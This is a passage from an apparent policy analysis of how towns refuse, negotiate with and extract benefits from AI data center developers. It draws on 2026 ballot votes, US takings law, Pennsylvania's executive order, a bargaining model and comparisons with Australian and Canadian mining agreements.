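| Rejected another permission or negotiating terms | 2 |
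| Opposed data centers in a non-binding vote | 9 |
| Rejected a review requirement for data centers and other projects | 1 |

The last row shows Harwood, North Dakota, the industry's only win. Other counts broadly agree. CNBC, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), also found 41 measures in 10 states. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) gives the same number of states. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) puts the total at nearly 40 and also names Harwood as the exception.

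Mahoney overstates the legal effect, however, in writing that voters in all the other places either banned data centers or halted every planned one. Nine of the 40 votes were non-binding, and others could still allow a project. Grove City, Ohio, for example, will hold a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Boulder City, voters rejected a measure that, according to Bonatesta, would have added data centers to the approved uses for one area of land. The Federation of American Scientists had instead described the measure as a proposed ban.

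Voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected a summary of terms meant to guide the village's negotiations with the data center company EdgeConneX. Few communities near a mine or a data center get this chance to refuse before their officials sign a final contract.

All six local votes earlier in 2026 had also favored limits, and Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, scheduled more for December. These results are strong evidence of opposition in the places that voted, but weaker evidence about the rest of the country, because residents are more likely to force a vote where a project has already angered them. More than half of the November measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mahoney.

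### When a refusal does not hold

Residents of Frederick County, Maryland, also wanted a November 2026 referendum, to cancel a 2,614-acre overlay zone (an area with additional zoning rules) that the county council had approved to allow data centers. Maryland's Supreme Court blocked the vote on the grounds that zoning ordinances are not subject to referendum and that the question was in any case unclear, the Federation of American Scientists reports. The county has since reached a development agreement with the developer.

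Under the court's ruling, the veto in Frederick County belonged to the council, which had chosen not to use it. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, had more power and rejected four rezonings in November. State law therefore determines whether residents can overrule their council. If they have no right to vote on the decision, a large petition or a hostile public meeting does not give them the power to overturn it.

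A council that refuses a data center may have to defend its decision in court. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, a small farming community near Ann Arbor, Michigan, declined to rezone about 575 acres of farmland for a data center proposed by the developer Related Digital. Within days, the company and the landowners sued, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning, which means using zoning to keep out a lawful land use entirely. Michigan law forbids this if there is a demonstrated need for the use in the area, unless the community has no suitable place for it.

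The board settled in October through a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce. The township allowed the project to go ahead in return for limits on how the developer could build and run the site, and about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and community projects. The data center, part of the Stargate program, costs $7 billion according to LeRoy's article, so the payment is about 0.2% of the investment.

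No judge had ruled that the refusal was unlawful, and the township might have won. But as a small local government, it had to weigh that chance against years of legal bills and the possibility that the project would proceed without any of the promised conditions. A native title group in Australia that is nearing arbitration also takes a risk if it keeps refusing.

Pennsylvania law gives developers a similar argument. Towns there must allow every kind of land use somewhere, according to Fair Shake Environmental Legal Services and PennFuture's *Governor Shapiro's Data Center Executive Order*. A town can confine data centers to an industrial district, but it cannot ban them outright. The zoning in force when a developer applies governs the application, so a town that waits for a proposal before changing its code may be too late. In August, Columbia Gorge News reported Governor Josh Shapiro as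 saying that a developer in Montgomery County was in litigation over opposition from residents and local officials. He did not name the company.

Developers do not always fight local opposition, because even one with a good case may decide that another site is cheaper than a long dispute. *‘An imperfect solution’ gains traction in data center fight* (Cheuk, 2026) reports figures from the news outlet Heatmap that at least 20 proposed data center projects, worth more than $41.7 billion, ended after local opposition in the first three months of 2026. The figures do not separate projects that lost a vote from those that the developer withdrew, so it is unclear how many ended because of legal power.

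### Why towns negotiate payments instead of demanding them

A town willing to accept a data center will usually want something in return, and the US Constitution limits what it can demand. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The US Supreme Court has applied this rule in a series of cases to exactions, the land or money a government requires in exchange for a building permit.

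*Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) concerned a couple who wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one. The commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk along their stretch of beach. One of its reasons was that the new house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The Court struck down the condition because a path along the beach would not help people on the road see the ocean. Under the decision, an exaction must have an "essential nexus" with the harm the project would cause.

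The Court added a limit on the size of the demand in *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994). An Oregon city would let a store expand only if the owner gave up land for a public greenway and a bicycle path. The greenway and path had some connection to the project, which would increase flooding and traffic, but the city had not shown "rough proportionality" between the land it wanted and the harm it expected.

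In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida water agency denied a permit after a landowner refused to pay for work on public wetlands several miles from the site. The Court held that these tests also apply when an agency demands money, and when it denies a permit because the owner refuses its demand. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a California county required a man to pay $23,420 in traffic fees, set by a standard schedule, before he could put a manufactured home on his land. The Court ruled that fees set by legislation are not exempt from the tests, but it left open how closely a standard fee must match the effects of each project.

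Under these rules, a town could probably make a data center developer pay to repair roads its trucks will damage, or to enlarge a water main the site will use. If the developer otherwise qualified for the permit, the town would have trouble defending a demand for $20 million to fund local programs unrelated to the project's effects.

Lancaster obtained a sum of that size by contract. A developer can agree to pay more than the town could lawfully demand in exchange for something the town does not owe it, such as a rezoning, a tax abatement or a promise to keep the rules unchanged during construction. If the developer signs willingly and accepts these benefits, it will struggle to argue later that the town took its money unlawfully.

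A town that withholds a permit until the developer signs the contract could still face a claim under *Koontz*, particularly if the developer was already entitled to the permit. Courts in many states also object when a council promises a rezoning as part of a private bargain. Some states have passed laws that authorize development agreements and set a public procedure for approving them.

In the United States, as under Australia's right to negotiate, a community can get more from an agreement than from a formal decision. The two countries differ in what happens when talks fail. An American developer that needs a rezoning is left without an approval, which gives the town a strong position, but one that can build by right may lose little by walking away. A town needs to know which kind of developer it is dealing with before it decides how much to ask for.

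### Pennsylvania's executive order

Until Shapiro's order of August 18, 2026, a developer in Pennsylvania could obtain a state permit to move earth and start work before the town had decided on zoning. David Sanko, who heads the state's association of township supervisors, told Meyer that local officials can feel pressure to approve a project once work has begun.

Accounts of the order disagree about what a developer must do before the state reviews its permit applications. Cheuk reports that the developer must either agree to a CBA with the local community or wait for all local approvals. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026) opens with a stricter version, in which the developer must both accept the governor's standards and receive local approval.

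The text of the Pennsylvania Governor’s Office's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026) matches neither description. It covers new permit applications for data centers with a peak demand above 25 MW, and it gives developers a choice about signing an agreement with the state:

| | Developer signs a consent order with DEP | Developer does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Review begins | As each application arrives | After all local approvals and any water authorizations |
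| DEP issues permits | One at a time, once the project has all local approvals | Only after DEP has received and reviewed every application |
| State programs that guarantee permit deadlines | Available, with the clock starting after local approval | Not available |

Every project above the threshold therefore needs its local zoning and subdivision approvals before DEP issues a permit. It must also be consistent with the local comprehensive plan, which sets out how a community intends to use its land. No project needs a signed agreement with the town.

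The consent order is a contract with the state that commits the developer to the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) standards. These cover energy costs, jobs, the environment and community engagement. For example, the developer must pay for the new electric capacity the project needs and create at least 50 well-paid permanent jobs. A developer that does not meet the standards also loses access to the sales tax exemption, which may be a stronger reason to sign than faster permits.

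*The Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards*, from Pennsylvania's economic development department (DCED), requires a developer to commit to "good faith discussions" with the local government about a community benefits agreement. Before the data center opens, the developer must submit either the agreement or a report on the status of those discussions. The state's template for the consent order requires the developer to offer an agreement to municipal and county officials, according to Fair Shake and PennFuture, but state officials can negotiate different terms for each project. The executive order mentions community benefits agreements only once, where it directs the department to prepare advice on them for local governments.

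Nunavut's rule requires an agreement with Inuit before a major project starts, and deadlocks go to an arbitrator. Pennsylvania's order requires local approval but does not require the town and the developer to sign an agreement.

The order strengthens an existing local veto but creates no new one. If a town lawfully refuses a rezoning, the developer can no longer use state permits to start work and pressure the council. If the zoning allows the data center by right, the town must still approve plans that comply. The town also cannot impose a moratorium while it rewrites its code, because Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that state planning law gives municipalities no such power. Fair Shake and PennFuture therefore advise towns to update their zoning now.

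The new sequence also has a drawback for the towns. A council may have to decide before DEP has assessed the project's environmental effects, as Bockis, Dixon and Witmer point out in *Pennsylvania Data Center Order Makes Consent Agreements Key*. Traditional owners in the Northern Territory have the same difficulty when they decide before exploration. A Pennsylvania town can reduce the problem by requiring its own studies, if its ordinance allows this and it can either pay for expert advice or charge the developer for it.

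Bockis and colleagues, who advise on development projects, also question whether the order is lawful in every case. Some permit programs require DEP to act within a fixed period, and the order cannot override state or federal law. If DEP denied an application because it had refused to start reviewing it, the developer could challenge the decision. Asked about his authority, Shapiro said he was acting within it "without question". But he or a later governor can rescind the order at any time, so towns have less security than they would under a statute.

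The order's main effect may be to discourage speculative proposals. Public databases listed more than 100 data center projects in Pennsylvania in August. Only 58 had discussed permits with DEP, and five had all the permits they needed for their first phase, according to the governor's press release. A developer without a customer or financing now has to win local approval before it can get even an earthmoving permit. But residents may still have to spend months opposing a project that would never have been built.

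### Proposals in Illinois and Michigan

Lawmakers in Illinois and Michigan have proposed making community benefits agreements mandatory. Neither proposal was law when Cheuk described them on September 1, 2026. Illinois's POWER Act would require a data center developer to reach an agreement with either a coalition of community organizations or an advisory board that the municipal government sets up. In Michigan, a package of bills from Democratic state senators, which Governor Gretchen Whitmer supports, would require the local government and the developer to reach an agreement before zoning approval could proceed. Democrats won control of the Michigan House in November, which may improve the chances of similar legislation in the next session.

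Both proposals go further than Pennsylvania's order. If a project can't advance without a town's signature, and nobody else can sign for the town, the town can stop the project by refusing to sign. Nunavut prevented this with arbitration. In Illinois, a residents' coalition might hold the power to refuse instead of the council, which would help residents who oppose a project their elected officials favor.

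The industry objects mainly to the delay. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told Cheuk that a developer could negotiate for 10 or 12 months and the project could still fail. Lawmakers could set a deadline, but they would have to decide what happens if it passes without an agreement. Approving the project anyway would recreate the weakness of Australia's right to negotiate, while refusing it automatically would reward a community for stalling.

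A compulsory agreement may also be easier to challenge in court than a voluntary one. Contracts help towns avoid the limits on exactions because the developer chooses to sign. If state law makes signing a condition of approval, a developer could argue that the payment is an exaction and that *Nollan* and *Dolan* should apply. The argument would be stronger for a project that the zoning already allows than for one that needs a rezoning. Legislators could lower the risk by requiring the parties to address noise, traffic and water, as Pennsylvania's standards do, and leaving larger payments to negotiation.

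## How delay and relocation set the price of consent

A community that can refuse a project can ask for something in return for its consent. How much it gets depends on what the developer would lose by waiting or going elsewhere. A mining company cannot move its ore, while an AI company may have several possible sites but usually wants to build quickly.

### A simple bargaining model

Four quantities describe the bargain:

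- S is what the developer gains from this site over its next-best option, counting the cost of any delay. It is the most the developer would pay for consent.
- c is the harm to the community if the project goes ahead, expressed in money. It is the least the community would accept.
- P is the payment, including the value of jobs, roads and anything else the developer provides.
- b is the community's bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1.

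A deal is possible only if S is greater than c. The payment is then:

P = c + b(S − c)

Suppose S is $100 million and c is $40 million, leaving a gain of $60 million for the two sides to divide. A community with no bargaining power (b = 0) receives $40 million, just enough to cover the harm. If b is 0.5, it receives $70 million. If b is 1, it receives the full $100 million, and the developer is no better off than with its next-best option.

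The law changes S as well as b. If the community has a veto, the developer's next-best option is another site or no project. If a government can approve the project anyway, the developer can build on the same site without consent, and S shrinks to the cost of the conflict the developer expects. The least the community would accept also falls, because the community would suffer most of the harm whether or not it signed. A native title group facing arbitration in Australia is in this position.

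### What conflict costs a mine

The best-known estimates come from *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs* (Franks, Davis and colleagues, 2014), which draws on interviews with 45 people, mostly from mining, oil and gas companies, and an analysis of 50 prolonged or escalated mining disputes. Several interviewees said that each week of production delayed by conflict had cost about US$20 million at a large mine with capital spending of US$3 billion to US$5 billion. The public accounts of a Latin American mine showed a similar figure, with a nine-month delay during construction adding US$750 million to the project's costs.

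Delay costs much less before construction. Interviewees estimated about US$10,000 a day in early exploration and up to US$50,000 a day once drilling is under way.

These figures show how expensive a dispute can be at a large mine, but not how often disputes happen. The researchers picked cases they knew from fieldwork or that others had documented, and every case involved serious conflict. Outsiders cannot check the weekly figure because the interviews were confidential. That figure also measures lost value, while the Latin American figure measures added costs, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

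In *Community benefit agreements and impact assessment*, a doctoral thesis at Simon Fraser University, Gunton (2024) compared the cost of delay with the cost of an agreement at one mine, the Mary River iron mine on Baffin Island. The mine has had an agreement with the Qikiqtani Inuit Association since 2013, and the agreement's terms are public. Gunton modeled the mine's cash flows from 2013 to 2038 and converted them to present value, discounting later cash flows by 8% a year.

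| Mary River mine | Present value, millions of 2023 Canadian dollars |
|---|---|
| Value to the company with no conflict and no agreement costs | 1,294 |
| Cost of the agreement | 95 |
| Cost of a one-year delay before construction | 102 |
| Cost of a one-year delay during construction | 135 |

The agreement costs just over 2% of the mine's total cash costs of about $4.5 billion. Some of its terms save the company money. Gunton estimates that hiring Inuit workers saves $26 million, because the company would otherwise fly in more workers from elsewhere in Canada. A job guarantee can therefore be worth a lot to a community and cost the developer nothing.

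Gunton concludes that a fair agreement is likely to pay off even for a company that cares only about profit, but this depends on how likely conflict is. Spending $95 million to avoid a $102 million delay makes financial sense only if the chance of the delay is above 93%. For a delay during construction, the threshold is 70%. Gunton considers it reasonable to treat conflict as certain at Mary River because Nunavut law requires an agreement. In a region without that rule, a company might risk a one-year delay, though a two-year delay would lower the first threshold to about 50%. The delays in the thesis are hypothetical, and their estimated cost includes only postponed profits, so a real conflict with blockades or damaged equipment could cost more.

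Mary River also shows how much the community's alternative matters in the bargaining model. This example treats the $95 million as the payment and assumes, for illustration, that the mine does $50 million of harm. If Inuit could have stopped the mine, S would be $1,294 million and b only about 0.04. If they could only have delayed it by a year, S would be $102 million, c would be close to zero because the harm would come anyway, and b would be about 0.9. The same payment could therefore reflect very weak or very strong bargaining. The second case is probably nearer the truth, because an arbitrator can set the terms if Inuit refuse to sign.

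### What delay costs a data center

Revenue and cost per gigawatt roughly indicate what an AI company loses when a data center opens late. OpenAI had about 1.9 GW of computing capacity in 2025 and more than $20 billion in annualized revenue, according to Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending*. That is about $10.5 billion per gigawatt a year. Epoch AI estimates that a large technology company spends $8.5 billion a year to own and run a gigawatt of computing equipment, with the cost of the chips and buildings spread over their working lives.

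The difference of $2 billion a year is a crude estimate of what a company loses if a one-gigawatt data center opens a year late, provided the company has not yet paid for the building or chips. The true figure could be much lower, because OpenAI also has to pay for staff and research, and Epoch AI's cost estimate rises to $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts only three years, which would eliminate the difference. But OpenAI says it is short of computing capacity, so it may value an early opening more than its current revenue suggests.

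A finished data center that cannot open loses far more. The owner would lose $10.5 billion in annual revenue and save only the cost of electricity, about $0.6 billion under Epoch AI's assumptions, for a net loss of about $9.9 billion a year.

The table applies these figures to a one-gigawatt campus. The $200 million harm and the bargaining power of 0.25 are illustrative assumptions.

| Developer's next-best option | S | P |
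|---|---|---|
| An equally good site, ready one month later | $170 million | No deal |
| An equally good site, ready six months later | $1 billion | $400 million |
| Leaving a finished campus idle for six months | $5 billion | $1.4 billion |

A developer can afford to pay a community a large sum for a site that saves six months, even if another site would be just as good in the end. If the site saves only a month, the developer would rather build elsewhere than compensate the community for the harm.

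A gigawatt data center loses about $190 million for each week it sits idle, more than nine times what a large mine loses. But it also costs roughly ten times as much to build, so the loss is no larger in proportion to the investment. A developer that neither owns nor uses the chips, such as Crusoe at Abilene, may bear only part of that loss and so offer the town less to avoid delay.

### How many projects opposition has stopped

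A developer's fear of delay also depends on how often local opposition succeeds. Several groups keep count, but they count different things.

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) covers projects that local opposition blocked or delayed, and *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (Jacobs, 2026) reports the group's figures for the following quarter. Relae's count, reported in Planetizen's *Data center cancellations double* (2026), includes only cancellations. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), published by the carbon management company Carbon Direct, covers projects that were either at least 100 MW or explicitly meant for AI. It excludes projects that failed for reasons other than local opposition, such as trouble connecting to the grid.

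| Source | Period | Outcome counted | Projects | Announced investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in Jacobs | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae, in Planetizen | July–September 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Gutierrez | January 2024–mid-May 2026 | Canceled, withdrawn or stalled | 46 | $137–172 billion |

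The rows do not form a trend, and they overlap because Gutierrez used Data Center Watch as a source. Relae counted 16 cancellations, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments used their legal power to end 11 of the 16 projects, formally denying seven and stopping four through zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

The share of all projects that fail is harder to estimate. Jacobs reports that opposition affected more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in the second quarter, but the group may be more likely to notice a project once people are fighting it. The research firm Sightline checked a list of 110 data centers due to open in 2025, whether or not residents opposed them, and found that more than a quarter were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). By February 2026, Sightline had recorded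 only nine cancellations.

The dollar totals deserve even more caution because they add up announced investments, some of which developers might never have made. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers, accepts that delays and cancellations are happening but criticizes reports that treat unfounded announcements as real projects. Even for the Saline Township data center, which is under construction, published cost estimates range from the $7 billion in LeRoy's article to $16 billion in Fortune (2026) and $43 billion in *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026).

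The totals also do not show how many of the projects went ahead elsewhere. A developer that quickly finds another site loses much less than the announced investment.

### How easily data centers can move

The common description of data centers as footloose, or able to go almost anywhere, is closest to the truth before a developer commits to a site. Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* reports that a company called Milldam now assesses local political opinion so that developers can avoid hostile areas.

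Where a data center can go depends partly on the type of computing it does. Training a model can happen far from cities because no customer is waiting for each calculation. But training can occupy thousands of chips for months, and the chips usually have to work closely together, so a developer cannot easily split the work among many small sites. Inference, or running a finished model to answer users' requests, is more sensitive to distance. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators generally cannot postpone a request without making the service worse. But a signal can cross the United States and back in about a tenth of a second, which hardly matters to someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer, so much of this work can also move between states.

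Power restricts both kinds of data center more than distance does. Mughees and colleagues explain that a region with plenty of electricity may have little to spare at the point where a campus would connect, because of limits on nearby lines and transformers. New power plants also seem unlikely to open up other sites quickly. At the end of 2025, about 1,312 GW of power plants and 749 GW of storage were waiting to connect to the US grid. Those queues do not include data centers, so they do not show how long a developer would wait for its own connection.

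At $2 billion per gigawatt a year, a site that offers power two years sooner is worth about $4 billion more per gigawatt to the developer. This may explain why Microsoft took the site next to Abilene so quickly after OpenAI moved its planned expansion elsewhere. The town does not automatically get a share of that value. A landowner or utility that knows the connection is scarce can charge more for it, leaving less for the town to bargain over. A developer that builds its own gas plant has more sites to choose from.

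Construction then makes it harder for the developer to leave. Epoch AI estimates that a typical gigawatt costs $44 billion, of which $30 billion pays for computing hardware that the owner could install in another building. Most of the remaining $14 billion pays for things that are hard to move, such as the building and its power and cooling systems, so S rises as the developer spends this money.

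Franks and colleagues found that timing also affects what a community can win. Mining companies were more likely to withdraw or fundamentally redesign the project when conflict came early. When it came late, they tended to adjust the design or pay for social programs, which compensate for harm without reducing it. At Quellaveco, a planned copper mine in Peru, Anglo American agreed to draw water from other sources and restore a river after mining ended. The redesign raised the project's estimated cost from US$3.3 billion to US$5 billion. A community that mainly wants less harm should therefore negotiate early, even though the developer can leave more easily at that stage.

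After groundbreaking, a town can use the higher S only if the developer still needs something from it, and most towns have given their approval by then. Developers have good reason to insist on fixed rules before they start, since a town could otherwise raise its price once they had spent billions. A fairer compromise is to approve one phase at a time, fixing the terms of the current phase and requiring a new agreement for any expansion. The Raglan agreement worked this way for certain expansions of the mine.

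### Competition among towns

Competition lowers the payment because it gives the developer a better alternative. Suppose two towns have equally good sites, and a data center would do $200 million of harm in one and $150 million in the other. The first town would lose by accepting less than $200 million, so the second can win the project by asking for slightly less than that. If a third town also faces $150 million of harm, the price falls to about $150 million and the winner gains almost nothing. Towns bid in the same way when they offer tax abatements.

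Competition between towns should steer the project to the place where it does the least damage, but only if officials judge the harm correctly and count everyone who suffers it. Otherwise the project may go to the town that most underestimates the noise, or to one where the data center mainly bothers people across the town line.

Common standards can stop towns from undercutting each other. If a state required every developer to provide protections and benefits worth at least $250 million, the three towns could no longer bid the price down to $150 million. Pennsylvania's GRID standards have some of this effect, but a developer can decline them if it is willing to lose the sales tax exemption and wait longer for permits. A state's standards also apply only within its borders, so a developer may leave if meeting them costs more than it would lose by moving to another state.

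Maryland has encouraged counties to bargain individually. Hoplamazian reports that the governor's energy office told them to draw up "wish lists" for data center developers. A list may help a county remember what to ask for, but it doesn't stop another county from asking for less.

Widespread opposition can raise the price of consent even if towns never coordinate, because a developer that expects trouble at its next-best site has more reason to pay for consent at this one. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in early 2026, according to a June article in Fortune (2026). Data Center Watch found that legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria in the first quarter. Some offers are already large. NorthPoint Development, which wants to build a data center for Amazon in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, has offered each household $10,000 if the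 project goes ahead, Hoplamazian reports.

### Harms that residents will not sell

Some Hazle Township residents called the offer a bribe. Under the formula, enough money can make up for any harm. But people may object to the exchange itself, and a larger offer can then make them angrier.

After long protests over Indigenous rights, access to land and the environment, India's Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that a bauxite mine Vedanta Resources planned in the state of Orissa could proceed only with the support of the local village councils. All 12 councils rejected it, Franks and colleagues report. Saying that c was higher than anything the company could pay adds little if the villagers were not willing to name a price.

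Money has also failed to win approval for data centers. Heatmap describes a Google project that failed even though the local school district said it would welcome the tax revenue. In seven case studies, Gutierrez found that opponents' most consistent complaint was secrecy, including nondisclosure agreements, closed-door negotiations and the hidden identity of the company that would use the site. A developer can address some of these complaints by disclosing its plans early, which costs much less than a community fund. Gutierrez also argues that benefits negotiated late in the permitting process are failing to overcome opposition. But the data cover only projects that opposition canceled or stalled, so they cannot show how often a late offer works.

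The model also treats the community as one party with a single level of harm. But a payment that satisfies the average resident may be far too small for the family living beside the turbines, and money paid into the town budget may never reach that family. If 20 households each suffer $1 million in harm and no one else is harmed, a $20 million payment equals the total harm but leaves those households worse off unless the agreement directs the money to them.

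## What mining agreements have delivered

Some mining agreements have brought Indigenous communities millions of dollars a year, jobs and influence over how the mine operates. Others have paid almost nothing, and some may have left the community worse off than it would have been without an agreement. Researchers in Australia found more poor agreements than good ones. Canadian findings are more favorable, but few separate the effects of the agreement from those the mine would have had anyway.

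### Four kinds of outcome

A company may call an agreement a success because it contains a generous hiring target, while a resident calls it a failure because nobody in the family got a job. In the 2004 paper on Australian agreements, O’Faircheallaigh avoids this confusion by separating four kinds of outcome:

1. The effects of the negotiation itself. A group may have to settle who belongs to it and where its land ends before it can bargain. This can have lasting effects even if the talks fail.
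2. The contents of the agreement, such as an annual payment or a number of apprenticeships.
3. What the parties carry out.
4. The final effect on people's lives, including their incomes, skills, culture and relations with one another.

The last three can differ widely, as they did at the Mary River iron mine. The mine's goal for 2016 was for Inuit to do 25% of the work. Loxley (2019) reports in *Assessment of the Mary River Project* that by April 2017 they made up only 12.5% of the company's workforce, or about 100 people. Turnover among Inuit employees was 45%, so even the lower figure is a poor measure of how many households gained a steady income.

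Most research examines only the contents of agreements, because scoring a contract takes much less time than following a community for twenty years. The contents limit what can happen later, but companies and communities often fail to carry them out, so a high score shows only what an agreement could achieve.

### Scoring the contents

O'Faircheallaigh scores each part of an agreement separately. For environmental management, the score depends on how much influence the community gains over the mine's effects on its land:

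| Score | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Negative | The community gives up rights it already has |
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The developer promises the community that it will obey environmental law |
| 2 | The developer will consult the affected people |
| 3 | The community has a right to information and independent expert advice |
| 4 | The community can suggest improvements, and the operator must address them |
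| 5 | The two sides decide some or all environmental matters together |
| 6 | The community can act alone within set limits |

The scores only rank the provisions, so a 6 is not twice as good as a 3. A provision that scores 1 adds little, since the company must obey the law anyway. *Social Equity and Large Mining Projects* (O'Faircheallaigh, 2015) describes a few agreements that would score 6. Under these agreements, a community that fears imminent environmental damage can make the company suspend operations until independent experts have assessed the risk.

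The same scale would work for a data center. A developer that promises only to obey the town's noise ordinance would score 1, while one that shares its noise and water records and pays for an expert the town chooses would score 3.

For money, O'Faircheallaigh uses a single percentage:

payment share = total expected payments ÷ total expected value of output

Both totals cover the whole life of the project. The percentage lets readers compare a small quarry with a huge mine, but it does not show when the money will arrive or how certain it is.

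The Mary River agreement gives the Qikiqtani Inuit Association 1.19% of net sales revenue, which is revenue after production taxes, shipping and related costs. A separate royalty of up to 13% of net profit goes to Nunavut Tunngavik, the organization that represents Inuit across the territory. Loxley reports a company forecast that an expanded mine would pay $1.4 billion in this second royalty, 86% of it between 2030 and 2037. No royalty had yet come in when Loxley wrote, and the federal government later rejected the expansion.

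### What Australian agreements paid

O'Faircheallaigh's 2004 sample covered 73 mining and pipeline projects and included full copies of 46 of the agreements. Some agreements provided no money, while others paid more than 3% of the value of output. The payments O'Faircheallaigh found under the right to negotiate ranged from 0.001% to 0.5%.

For a mine that produces $400 million a year, those percentages mean:

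| Payment share | Annual payment |
|---|---|
| 0.001% (lowest under the right to negotiate) | $4,000 |
| 0.5% (highest under the right to negotiate) | $2 million |
| 3% (exceeded by some agreements in the full sample) | $12 million |

The best of these right-to-negotiate payments was 500 times the worst. Mine size does not explain the variation. Some small mines paid among the highest shares in the full sample, and some had unusually strong protections for the environment and cultural sites.

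Agreements tended to be either strong in every area or weak in every area, so communities that accepted low payments did not usually get better protection or more jobs in return. If a company offers a community little money, the rest of the offer probably needs close attention too.

A later study by O'Faircheallaigh examined 45 agreements over five years and found that a quarter were strong, a quarter brought minor benefits and half were "basket cases", according to Laurie (2007), in *Land-use contracts fail to deliver for Aborigines*. Some of the last group may be less bad than that phrase suggests, because Laurie also says it includes agreements that had simply delivered little. O'Faircheallaigh described the group in similar terms in a radio interview that KI First Nation (2008), a community in Ontario, reposted on its blog.

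Some agreements delivered very little. In New South Wales, a few offered local groups less than $100,000 in total over the life of a highly profitable mine. Almost all the agreements promised Aboriginal people some control over environmental damage, but they rarely got it. In the Western Australian goldfields, the director of the local land council said that fewer than 50 of about 3,000 Aboriginal residents had mining jobs, despite hundreds of small and medium-sized agreements in the region.

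The 2004 and 2007 findings are probably not independent, since the same researcher produced both and the samples likely overlap. But the Association of Mining and Exploration Companies also agreed that few agreements worked, though it blamed "opportunistic and mercenary lawyers" for advising Aboriginal groups to break them.

Graeme Neate, the president of the National Native Title Tribunal, offered a partial defense, telling Laurie that groups and companies had registered 264 Indigenous land use agreements, which suggested that people found them useful. But a group facing arbitration may sign even a poor agreement.

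Famous successes are also a poor guide to the average agreement. Marcia Langton, a professor of Indigenous affairs, told Laurie that bad agreements were often confidential, while the parties to good ones were willing to talk about them publicly. Published agreements will therefore tend to be the better ones.

The results do not seem to have become much more even since then. In 2021, O'Faircheallaigh still described outcomes in Australia and Canada as highly variable, with some groups gaining substantial income and influence and others little of either.

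### Diamonds, nickel and iron in northern Canada

The most favorable evidence comes from agreements at three diamond mines in northern Canada. *Impact and Benefit Agreements* (Prno, Bradshaw and Lapierre, 2010) combined several years of statistics with interviews and focus groups in Yellowknife, Dettah and Kugluktuk. It found that the agreements were generally meeting their objectives, especially in delivering benefits, although opinions differed somewhat between communities. *Assessing the effectiveness of Impact and Benefit Agreements* (Prno and Bradshaw, 2007), an earlier University of Guelph thesis, reached much the same conclusion about agreements in the Northwest Territories.

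These findings don't show that Canadian agreements are better than Australian ones, because Prno and colleagues compared each agreement with its own aims, while O'Faircheallaigh compared agreements with a common standard. An agreement with modest aims could pass the first test and fail the second. Prno and colleagues also called for research over a longer period, since a community can be satisfied with a mine's early years and still have few lasting benefits after it closes.

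Three Indigenous development corporations in the Northwest Territories have since released a review of 25 years of diamond mining. Canadian Mining Journal's *Indigenous corporations release report on NWT diamond mines* gives its main figures:

- 355 Indigenous jobs, including jobs at suppliers and in community services
- $39.6 million a year in employment income for local Indigenous residents
- $104 million a year in revenue for the corporations

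The income averages about $112,000 per job. These sums are large for a few small communities, but they do not measure how much people would have earned without the mines. The $104 million is revenue, from which the corporations must pay their own workers and suppliers, so adding it to the employment income would overstate residents' gains. The corporations that earned this revenue also released the review.

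Indigenous employment varies widely between mines. Loxley found that Indigenous workers held about 50% of the jobs at Voisey's Bay, a nickel mine in Labrador, and accounted for 29% of the hours worked at Agnico Eagle's mines in Nunavut. Both figures are far above Mary River's 12.5%. Part of the gap may come from the number of trained workers living nearby, which no company can change quickly. But Mary River had the lowest Indigenous employment target of the Canadian mines that Loxley compared, and it missed that target.

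A percentage can also be misleading when a mine grows. If Mary River doubled its workforce and hired no more Inuit, the Inuit share would fall by half even though nobody had lost a job. Loxley worried that the company would expand faster than Inuit could train for the new positions. In one projection, even if total Inuit wages doubled between 2017 and 2022, they would fall from $2.60 to $1.40 per tonne of ore. The amount per tonne matters because the deposit can be mined only once.

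### Separating the agreement from the mine

Suppose average income in a community rises from $30,000 to $40,000 after a mine opens under an agreement. If the mine alone would have raised income to $38,000, the agreement added $2,000. Using a comparison of incomes before and after the mine opened to measure the agreement's effect would give the full $10,000.

To estimate the effect of agreements, a researcher needs to compare communities that have them with similar communities near similar mines that don't. Northern Canada has few communities without agreements to compare. Levitan and Cameron's *Privatizing Consent?* reports that companies have negotiated agreements for every major mine proposed or developed there since the late 1990s. A researcher could instead compare strong agreements with weak ones, but many agreements are confidential. Communities with capable leaders may also win better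 agreements and prosper for other reasons, which would make the agreements look more effective than they are.

None of the Australian or Canadian studies described above solves this problem. The closest evidence concerns modern treaties, which settle who owns land and resources and often set rules for mining agreements. The economist Fernando Aragón compared First Nations that signed treaties between 1991 and 2006 with others that did not. Real average income rose 17% more in the treaty group, according to Yukon News' *First Nation final agreements spur mining development study finds*.

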